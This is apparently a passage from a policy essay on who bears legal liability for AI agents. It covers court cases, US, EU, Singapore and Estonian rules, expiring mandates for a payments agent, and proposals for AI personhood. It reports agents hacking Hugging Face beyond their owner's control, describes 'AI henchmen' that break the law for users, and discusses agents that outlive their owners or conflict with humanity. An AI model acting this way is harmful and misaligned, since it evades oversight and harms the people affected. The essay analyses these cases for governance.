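Courts rejected this excuse long before language models existed. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, cites a 1972 case in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a renewal its computer had issued. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the judges wrote. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

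*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied the same idea to a chatbot. Sookman (2024) explains that Jake Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue statement, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal agreed with him on every point. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

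The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that apparently nobody gave evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed it. Sookman later added that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, the airline had not built it with AI. He also thinks the airline might have defended itself by showing that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so a company with good evidence of care might win, leaving the customer to bear the loss.

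Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell proposed the law as AB 316, and the governor signed it in October 2025, as her office announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

In *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as banning any evidence about the AI system. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or companies.

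These exceptions matter for persistent agents. Matthias's programmer argued that he could not have foreseen what the Mars vehicle would learn, not that the vehicle was to blame, and a defendant in California can still make that argument. If the firm sued the vendor of Version B, AB 316 would stop the vendor from arguing that the agent had acted by itself, but the vendor could still argue that nobody at the firm had read the notes. The court would have to decide which people, if any, were at fault.

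Here the agent's memory can be useful evidence in court. A dated notes file shows what the firm could have discovered and when, so three months of unread notes would weaken a manager's claim that she had no warning. The same file could clear her if the agent wrote the false note an hour before it paid.

### Bills in Congress

Dickinson Wright explains that the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, though much existing law applies to them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, an agent's order can bind a company even if no human reviewed it. Federal hacking law fits less well because it generally requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. This requirement became a serious problem after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since the company may not have known what its agents were doing.

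Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Republican and a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill has separate tests for two groups:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

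The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group. The wording of the test for operators raises a problem, because a program can't be reckless in the sense that matters to a criminal court. Hawley's own description, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, avoids this problem. It makes users liable when they deploy agents recklessly, so the reckless state of mind is a person's, as Bryson would want.

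The bill has made little visible progress. MeriTalk's headline reported that the senators had introduced it, but in their own release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, they only "Announce" it. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described it as a proposal, alongside a House bill called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the House bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

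AI bills may have a better chance in the new Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Crowell & Moring see interest in AI legislation in both parties. However, President Trump can veto bills and has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. For now, companies have an accord that six technology executives signed with him in September, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

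Even if it passed, the Hawley–Murphy bill would not cover Version B, which hacked nobody and paid the wrong account using a valid login. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, is more relevant. It would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a release from Hawley's office.

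### Europe's rules on oversight

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), developers must design systems classed as high-risk so that a person can understand their limits, notice the temptation to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. Deployers of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who told an untrained employee to approve the system's decisions, with no power to refuse, would break this rule.

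The high-risk list includes systems that judge people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. If the loan officers' banks were in the EU, the list would probably cover the software that left them explaining refusals they couldn't change. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the firm would not have these duties for Version B.

The duties also do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. Until the duties apply, companies can prepare for the EU's most precise rule against rubber-stamp approval, but nobody can enforce it.

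The EU also dropped a proposed law that would have helped victims. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Losing these rules matters more with persistent agents than with stateless ones, because the evidence may be months of notes on the defendant's own computers.

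The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) partly addresses this gap by treating software as a product and letting courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. But it compensates only individuals, for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a company that never received its payment would have to rely on contract law.

### "Solely responsible"

Legislators are trying to place liability on the companies that build agents, but those companies are writing contracts that place it on their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders has updated its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake.

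This report is plausible, but the lawyers quote only those two words from the clause. A term that made customers solely responsible for checking an answer before they use it would be much narrower than one that covered everything an agent does. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* supports the broader reading, as it found that terms of service for agents treat the agents' actions as the user's. A firm about to sign should still read the clause, along with any promise by the provider to cover certain claims.

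Such a clause binds only the two companies. If Version B's payment went to a fraudster, the firm would ordinarily still owe the real supplier. The clause would then stop the firm from recovering the loss from the provider, but it couldn't stop the supplier from suing the provider if the supplier had a legal ground to do so.

The bigger problem is that the clause weakens the developer's incentive to make the model harder to deceive. Only the developer can train the model to be so, and it has less reason to do this once its customers bear the whole loss. Customers might restore some of the incentive by paying extra for a more careful agent, but few deployers can test which agents are more careful. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill (*S. 2937*, 2025), has a title headed "Unconscionable liability limitations", so its sponsors evidently expected contracts to undo some of what the law requires.

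### Authority that runs out

Several governance proposals limit an agent's authority rather than its memory. TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, an opinion piece by the head of Estonia's e-Residency programme for foreign entrepreneurs, explains how this might work. A firm could let an agent view its accounts without changing them, prepare a payment without approving it, or order from named suppliers up to a fixed amount. The permission could last for one transaction, one working day or one contract, and would then expire automatically.

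A firm should also be able to cancel an agent's access without changing the credentials of the person behind it. This is a good reason not to lend an agent an employee's own login, as the firm did in Version A. The agent in Version B has its own login but no end date.

Estonia's government began developing a register of AI agents in June 2026. Under the current plan, a person would receive a number linked to one or more agents, other services could see whether a person or a machine was acting, and the person would be liable for what the agents did. This account comes from someone who runs a programme whose members would use the register, so he has a stake in the idea. Nobody has yet tested the register on a disputed transaction.

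American bills contain similar ideas. Senator Mark Warner introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It would let consumers choose their own agent to deal with large online platforms, provided that the agent's authority is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable" (quoted in Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). A House bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards so that companies can identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

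Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority covered more of the chain in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance in four parts:

1. Before deployment, the organisation chooses suitable tasks and limits which tools and data the agent can reach.
2. It divides duties among the people involved, and sets checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse.
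3. Engineers test the agent before launch, release it gradually and keep monitoring it.
4. The organisation tells users what the agent may do and trains them to work with it.

All of this can be done with an agent that keeps its notes for years. The second part does most to keep people responsible, because it requires an organisation to assign each duty to someone before anything goes wrong.

### Public offices and medieval dogs

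A business can accept the risk of a bad agent, and its customers can usually go elsewhere. People who depend on a benefits office can't, so the conditions for using AI there should be stricter. Chris Schmitz and Bryson (2026), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, worry about what they call "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility drains away between the machine and the institution. They argue that AI doesn't make these sinks inevitable, because they result from choices about how to design the technology and the office. They set three conditions for bringing AI in:

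- There are clear and just human lines of accountability.
- The people whose work the AI assists can verify that it is functioning correctly.
- The AI doesn't reduce the office's capacity for legitimacy and stewardship, meaning its ability to act with proper authority and to look after what the public has entrusted to it.

Suppose an agent advises a caseworker to refuse a disability claim. If accountability ended with her, it would be clear who was responsible, but this would be unjust if she had no power to overrule the agent. She would also need to see the records and rules the agent relied on, so that she could verify its advice. If the agent also drew on impressions from earlier claims that nobody could reconstruct for an appeal, the office should not use it for refusals at all. Letting the caseworker verify the advice is the hardest of these conditions for a persistent agent to meet,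 because she may have to do so again whenever its notes change.

A group at Harvard has looked further back for a model. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain borrow from medieval English animal law. They classify AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

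| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": a free model that thousands of people have modified |
| **High risk** | "Pit bull": software that ranks emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners of the first two kinds pay for the harm their agents cause, and pit bulls need closer regulation. Society mostly tolerates foxes. The group wants regulation that keeps wolves away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that state an agent's owner, identity, permissions and capabilities. For agents that nobody can trace, he suggests industry-funded insurance pools, government compensation funds and liability modelled on that of corporations, which comes close to legal personhood.

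Version B would be a pit bull, because it has a clear owner and can send money to strangers. It is harder to say when a pit bull becomes a wolf, which has no owner. OpenAI lost control of its agents at Hugging Face, which the magazine offers as a version of the wolf scenario, but they clearly still had an owner. OpenAI reported their involvement within days, and people are now suing the company. Treating the agents as ownerless would have helped the one company that could have prevented the attack.

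### Version B on a 30-day mandate

Suppose the firm tries limited and expiring authority. It names the finance manager as the owner of Version B and gives the agent a written mandate:

1. The agent may pay only suppliers in the ledger, and only to the accounts listed there, which it can't edit.
2. It may pay up to 10,000 by itself. Above that, it prepares the payment and a person approves it.
3. Each note must record its source, and the agent can't mark anything as confirmed.
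4. The mandate ends after 30 days. To renew it, the finance manager reviews the new notes about money, accounts or permissions.

In month one, the fraudster emails to say that the supplier has changed banks. The agent records this as a claim made by email and passes the message to the accounts staff, who should phone the supplier. If they forget, the note appears in the finance manager's review at the end of the month. If she overlooks it too, the agent still can't use the new account in month four, because the ledger has the old one.

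The failures of these protections are related. If a member of the accounts staff skips the call and types the new number into the ledger, the limit on accounts no longer protects anybody, and the finance manager will probably assume that he checked. So if each protection failed one time in ten, the chance that a false email succeeds would be closer to one in ten than to the one in a thousand that unrelated failures would give.

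The mandate does make someone responsible for each failure. The member of staff answers for the missing call. The finance manager answers for signing a renewal without reading the notes, if she had time to read them. If the payment program let the agent use an account outside the ledger, the vendor answers for the faulty limit. The developer shares the blame if it found in testing that the model often treats emails as verified and told nobody.

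On day 31, after the mandate has expired, the agent still has its notes, including any false ones, but it can't act on them. If the finance manager renews the mandate, the agent can act on them again, so her review has to cover the notes too. Automatic renewal would turn the mandate back into the open-ended login the firm began with.

If each monthly review takes two hours, the firm spends 24 hours a year on them. Someone has to cover for the finance manager when she is on holiday in August, or the suppliers go unpaid. A monthly review also can't recover a payment made on day three, so the limit on accounts matters more than the expiry date.

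### Is the named owner only a scapegoat?

The mandate works only if the finance manager can carry out the duties it gives her. A firm could put her name on the form, give her forty agents and blame her when one of them fails. If she could not supervise that many, she would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent, and the firm's records would make the blame look justified.

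The objection is serious because agents can work much faster than their supervisors. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that detailed human supervision is often impossible at the speed and volume of agents' work, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the attack on Hugging Face. One person spending ten seconds on each would need 24 working days to read them.

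A named owner who can't follow each of the agents' actions can still set limits, choose which events trigger an alarm and decide when everything stops. Similarly, a pilot who can't steer during an automatic manoeuvre is still responsible for checking the equipment beforehand. It is fair to hold the owner responsible for those choices, but not for missing one message among 50,000.

Firms also need a way to find out whether an owner really controls an agent, and the approval rate alone can't show this. One of ITPro's interviewees suggests that people who approve 99% of an agent's proposals are probably rubber-stamping them, but if the agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% as well. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 payments a month, of which 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects those 20. Someone who rejects 20 at random has the same approval rate but catches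 a wrong payment only about once every five months. A better test is to plant some false invoices and count how many the reviewer catches.

Even a good reviewer needs permission to refuse. Lee and colleagues found a workplace where people had to defend departing from the AI's recommendation, but not following it. An owner who has to justify every suspension to an impatient sales director has only formal power to stop the agent. She needs to be able to stop it first and explain afterwards, without being penalized if nothing was wrong.

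Estonia's plan to make a natural person liable for an agent works well for an entrepreneur who chooses the agent, sets its limits and keeps the profits. In a large company, though, the directors might register a junior employee, who would carry a liability she can't afford for a system she didn't choose. One remedy would be to register only people who can withdraw the agent's authority, and to make the company pay for any harm.

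Some recent legal efforts target executives instead. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally as well as the company, and Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison for damage their products do. Unlike junior owners, executives can hire more reviewers or cancel the product. But they may know little about a particular agent, and punishing them for a failure that nobody reported to them would be another kind of scapegoating. The test of what someone knew, or had reason to know, matters as much for them as for the finance manager.

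Even with enough time, information and power, the owner won't be able to prevent every harm. When she couldn't have prevented one, there may be nobody to blame, as Matthias feared, but she can still explain to the victim what happened, and the firm can still compensate them. The firm also has a reason to change the mandate.

In most cases that look like scapegoating, though, someone more senior could have prevented the harm. If the finance manager writes in May that she can't review forty agents properly, and the firm's director tells her to carry on, the director has accepted the risk of whatever she misses in June.

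## Should some AI agents be made answerable themselves?

The mandate for Version B works because the firm can appoint a finance manager and an unpaid supplier can sue the firm. Some agents may have no such manager or firm. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms somebody, there is no deployer to sue or owner to question.

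In 2018, Bryson granted that moral agency might be a simpler way to control a very opaque AI system, but said that nobody had demonstrated the need for it. Several writers think that persistent agents will demonstrate that need, or that the law should be ready if they do. They disagree about what the law should give such an agent, and their proposals require very different amounts of persistence.

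### What the law might give an agent

The oldest and least demanding proposal comes from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), in which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued that a program can be a source of good or harm even if it has no feelings or intentions. They called such a program accountable but not responsible, meaning that people may condemn what it does and act against it, as they restrain a dog that bites, without supposing that it deserves blame. As sanctions, they suggested monitoring and modifying the program, disconnecting it, or deleting it without a backup. They also thought their view would free people from having to find a human to blame no matter what. That would have some value in a firm where the easiest person to blame is a clerk with 90 seconds for each invoice.

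Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers for its own purposes. A legislature can confer some of these without the others, so an agent might have to keep contracts and pay damages without being able to vote. Their main model is maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that agents could register with an official body. Registration would license an agent to do business, and a court could take away both the licence and the agent's money.

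Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a more dangerous kind of AI. They expect that if companies build human-level AI that makes its own long-term plans, its goals will by default conflict with ours. Each side would then have reason to disable the other first, even though the fight would badly harm both. As a remedy, they propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that companies and nation-states already have these rights.

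An example with invented numbers helps explain why this might work. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves it with 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. If they can also trade in peacetime, and the trade is worth a further 4 to each side over the years ahead, peace is worth 7. That is more than the 5 from a surprise attack, so neither side gains by breaking the peace.

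A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0. So the rights can make peace stable but can't guarantee that it starts. The extra 4 also comes from what Salib and Goldstein call "long-run, small-scale" transactions, so an AI system that ends on Friday and has no goals beyond that day would not receive it.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would give agents duties but not necessarily rights. They call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law treats the agent's actions as its own and can judge whether they break a rule. They answer the objection that AI is only a tool with the example of a knife. We blame the stabber, not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

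Their main worry is "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that is advantageous. They want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. In high-stakes settings, especially government, users might first have to demonstrate that their agent does refuse. People would remain liable too, but O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that human liability isn't enough, because it may be unjust to hold a user fully responsible when an agent carries out an innocent order by criminal means. The participants who read about hacked bank accounts seemed to agree, since they blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the crime.

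This proposal needs hardly any persistence, because a stateless agent can refuse an illegal order, but it needs some for offences that only become visible over time. For example, American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. An agent that prepares a shop's deposits and forgets each one would see every $9,000 deposit as ordinary. O'Keefe and colleagues also list erasable memory among the features that would make AI henchmen effective, because it leaves investigators with less evidence. Wiping Version A's memory would therefore hinder investigators unless the firm keeps a log.

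| Proposal | What the agent would have | How people would enforce it | What has to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Standing as a source of good or harm | Repair, disconnection, deletion | The program |
| Leibo and colleagues | A tailored set of rights and duties | Seizing its money and its registration | An identity, and assets |
| Salib and Goldstein | Rights to contract, own property and sue | Loss of property and future trade | Property, and goals that reach years ahead |
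| O'Keefe and colleagues | Legal duties, with or without rights | Design before release, and penalties for people | Little beyond the model |

### What a sanction needs in order to work

Leibo and colleagues give several purposes for sanctions, including deterring others, satisfying people's sense of justice, taking a faulty agent out of service, and reforming it. Anyone with access to the servers can switch off a stateless program at least as easily as a persistent one. Deterrence requires more, since the agent has to hold back because of what would happen to it afterwards.

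Holding an agent answerable requires the agent to persist. If a court in June fines an agent for something it did in March, the agent that pays has to be the one that acted. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent might copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" close a business and reopen it to escape its debts. They propose making identities hard to transfer and recording which agent created which. With Version A there is nothing suitable to fine, because the run that made the payment has ended and what remains is a model that thousands of other customers also use.

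The target must also have something to lose. Suppose an agent that trades with its own money could make 4,000 by a fraud that the authorities detect half the time. If it gains *g* from the fraud, and the authorities detect it with probability *p* and then take *L*, the threat deters it only if

*p* × *L* > *g*

So the court must be able to take more than 8,000. If the agent owns only 5,000, its average loss is 2,500 and the fraud is still profitable. Salib and Goldstein's case for property rights rests partly on this point, since a court can't threaten to take anything from an AI system that owns nothing.

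The agent also has to know the rule when it acts. In Chen's experiments, agents broke rules that had dropped out of their summaries, and a larger fine wouldn't have put those rules back.

Lastly, the threat has to change what the agent does. An agent can have a bank balance without caring about it, and then taking the money won't deter it. The workshop report notes that agents which simply do what their users intend would lack many of the motives that restrain human officials, such as fear of prison, a damaged reputation or a lawsuit. Somebody would have to build in a concern for the agent's own future. That concern is close to what Bengio wants to keep out of AI, and to the motives that Bryson wants designers to omit.

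Salib and Goldstein argue from game-theoretic models, and Leibo and colleagues largely from history and philosophy. Neither approach is evidence that a fine would change the behaviour of an agent built on a language model. A persistent agent could at least record the fine in its notes and read it before the next payment. A stateless agent could learn from the fine only if someone at the firm rewrote its instructions.

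O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on design, which avoids much of this difficulty. *Law-Following AI* compares a good henchman to a drug smuggler who obeys the traffic laws so that the police won't stop him. An agent that kept the law only to avoid fines would do the same, and would break the law whenever detection was unlikely. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses an alternative, an agent that accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct. Such an agent is hard to build because, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues, systems trained by deep learning aren't code in the ordinary sense, so a developer can't simply make unlawful conduct impossible. If the training fails and the agent harms someone, the victim still needs somebody to pay compensation.

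### The empty defendant

Bryson wrote the best-known argument against AI personhood with two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant. *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) accepts much of what Leibo and colleagues later argued: legal personality is a useful fiction, a legislature can confer it in parts, and nothing prevents a legislature from conferring it on a robot. The article objects that a legal duty is worthless if nobody can enforce it.

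They use the International Tin Council as a warning. States set up the Council and used it to try to corner the world tin market. It borrowed heavily, the price collapsed, and it couldn't repay its debts. The creditors asked the English courts to make the member states pay instead. In 1989 the House of Lords refused, because the creditors' contracts were with the Council and not with the states.

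Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expect people to use electronic persons to avoid liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to a robot with its own legal personality and almost no money, and leave the victims to sue the robot. Courts can sometimes hold the people who control a company liable for what it owes, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. Bryson has called an AI legal person the ultimate shell company. In her view, treating an organisation as a person works only because real people face consequences when it does wrong.

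Leibo and colleagues' remedy for empty accounts could make this problem worse. They describe the Roman *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could do business on the owner's behalf, and suggest that agents might have to hold registered capital or insurance. They explain that in Rome the owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund. Suppose the firm gives Version B a fund of 50,000, and the agent sends 400,000 of suppliers' money to a fraudster. With a Roman cap, the suppliers would share 50,000 and the firm would owe nothing more. Without the cap, the fund would be a useful first source of compensation and the firm would owe the rest. An accountability rule shouldn't leave victims worse off than they would be under ordinary law, which makes the firm answer for its software.

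The objection is weaker when an agent has no owner, because then no one's liability can shrink. Leibo and colleagues considered requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but judged that the rule would fail when sponsors die or hide behind anonymous networks. Bryson and her co-authors had also seen that if no human directs a robot, a court looking for a person behind it would find nobody, and they took this as a reason not to make robots legal persons. But an agent that pays for its own servers would exist whether or not the law called it a person.

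The law on ships may be a better guide than either side allows. O'Keefe and colleagues say that legal proceedings against a thing are really about people's relations to that thing. A court can sell a ship to pay for a collision without anyone thinking that the ship did wrong. A legislature could likewise let courts seize the money an ownerless agent controls and order its hosting company to shut the agent down, without giving the agent any right to own property or sue. The agent's trading partners would still have no one to hold to a contract, but they could protect themselves by refusing to deal with agents that have no sponsor. That would also make such agents harder to run.

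### Punishment that somebody can delete

Bryson also argues that good AI systems are modular, meaning that engineers build them from separate parts. If one part produced something like pain when a court punished the system, its owner could remove that part, which nobody can do to a human prisoner.

The argument applies very well to the parts of an agent outside the model. Someone can quickly delete a note about a fine, or refill an account that a court has emptied. It applies less neatly to the model itself, because engineers can't always find a learned behaviour in the weights and remove it. But they can replace the whole model and give the new one the old agent's name and files. The punishment would last only as long as whoever controls the agent wants it to.

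Making the sanction hurt also raises a moral problem. It would require building a machine that can suffer in order to have something to punish, and Bryson thinks that would be wrong. If the machine just calculates that it will have less money, this problem doesn't arise, but the sanction works only as well as the calculation. Supporters can point out that companies respond to fines without feeling anything, but the people who run those companies have bonuses and jobs to protect.

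In his 2026 essay for the magazine Undark on the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi warns of "responsibility laundering". He argues that even limited personhood would formally approve the excuse that the machine did it. An agent can produce an apology, he says, but it can't bear a sanction, repair the damage or live with the consequences. Air Canada tried a version of this excuse without any law to support it, and lost. A statute that made chatbots persons might have given the airline a better argument.

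Schiavi's charge is serious against any proposal that moves liability from people to the agent. It is weak against O'Keefe and colleagues, who would add the agent's duties to the liability of the people behind it. Schiavi also sees promise in work on binding agents by law without treating them as legal subjects. His charge applies more to public appointments. Leibo and colleagues mention that Albania's government claimed in 2025 to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement to fight corruption. A human minister can resign over a bad contract, but if the AI minister approves one, voters will have to work out which human official to dismiss.

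### Electronic persons and the laws against them

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The request wasn't binding, and the new status was one of several options that the Parliament wanted the Commission to study. The blog review *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017) reports that British tabloids had already used a draft of the request to ridicule the EU shortly before the Brexit vote.

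More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against giving robots legal personality, and the European Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the European Parliament itself was saying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The AI Act puts its duties on the people and companies that develop and use AI.

Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so by law in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Both laws also cover animals and features of the environment, so they would prevent either state from making a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui. An Ohio bill from 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood.

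These laws deny AI legal personhood but don't limit what anyone may build, so Version B is as legal in Idaho as Version A. It is less clear whether they would stop a legislature or court from treating an agent as a legal actor with duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues carefully distinguish such an actor from a legal person, but under a 1928 definition that Bryson and her co-authors quote, imposing legal duties on something already makes it a legal person.

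Company law may also offer a way around such bans. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* describes how the law professor Shawn Bayern showed in 2014 that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The company is the legal person, and the algorithm makes its decisions. A law that denies personhood to AI would not obviously prevent this, because it does not restrict who may run a company. Argentina may make this workaround unnecessary. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, President Javier Milei has introduced legislation to create a "non-human corporation", a new legal category for companies without people in charge.

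Legislatures have options between a ban and full personhood. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010) suggested that courts first reinterpret existing law, that the law later grant limited personhood with strict liability, and that full personhood come only in the long term. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. The workshop report mentions another intermediate option, in which courts would judge both the AI's conduct and its developer's. The AI itself would pay nothing, but the more reasonably it behaved, the less care the law would demand of the developer.

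### Would forgetting now close off the option?

A country that required stateless AI today could still create answerable agents later. Memory, accounts and lasting credentials are mostly part of the software around a model, so developers could add them. The country would lose some experience of how agents behave over many years and which sanctions affect them, but it could recover part of this by keeping logs or running a few persistent agents under supervision.

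Granting an AI agent legal status is harder to undo than withholding it. Once an agent owns property and has contracts with thousands of people, a government that withdrew its status would also harm the people who relied on it. Persistence alone can also make an agent hard to withdraw. Leibo and colleagues describe an online community whose members have romantic relationships with AI companions and may experience the withdrawal of an old model as a death. They think such users have a strong motive to campaign for guarantees that companies will keep old models running. A society that wants to decide about legal status later therefore has some reason to be careful now about which AI agents it lets people grow attached to.

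A rule requiring AI systems to be stateless wouldn't stop people who ignored it or countries that never adopted it, and an agent that outlives its owner would probably come from one of them. Governments would need the power to find and stop such agents and seize their assets, even if every lawful system were stateless. They can create that power now without deciding whether AI agents should have personhood.

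Salib and Goldstein's argument makes the timing more urgent. If the kind of AI they describe arrived before the law gave it anything to gain from peace, there might be no time to legislate. A country that had kept lasting goals out of its AI systems would have less need of their bargain, because no system would plan far enough ahead to gain from it. But goals can come from training as well as from notes, so making AI systems stateless doesn't guarantee that they lack lasting goals. A government unsure whether it had succeeded could prepare contract rights in advance as insurance, at the risk of giving companies the liability shield that Bryson and her co-authors describe.

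Researchers could also try to answer Bryson's question about need with an experiment that gives two groups of similar firms the same persistent agents and the same rules. In one group a breach would cost the agent part of a budget it needs for its work, and in the other it would cost the firm the same amount. If the agents that faced their own losses broke fewer rules, even in cases that nobody at the firm could have foreseen, that would support making some agents answerable. If breaches fell only when the firms had to pay, the agent's budget would just be part of the firm's money.
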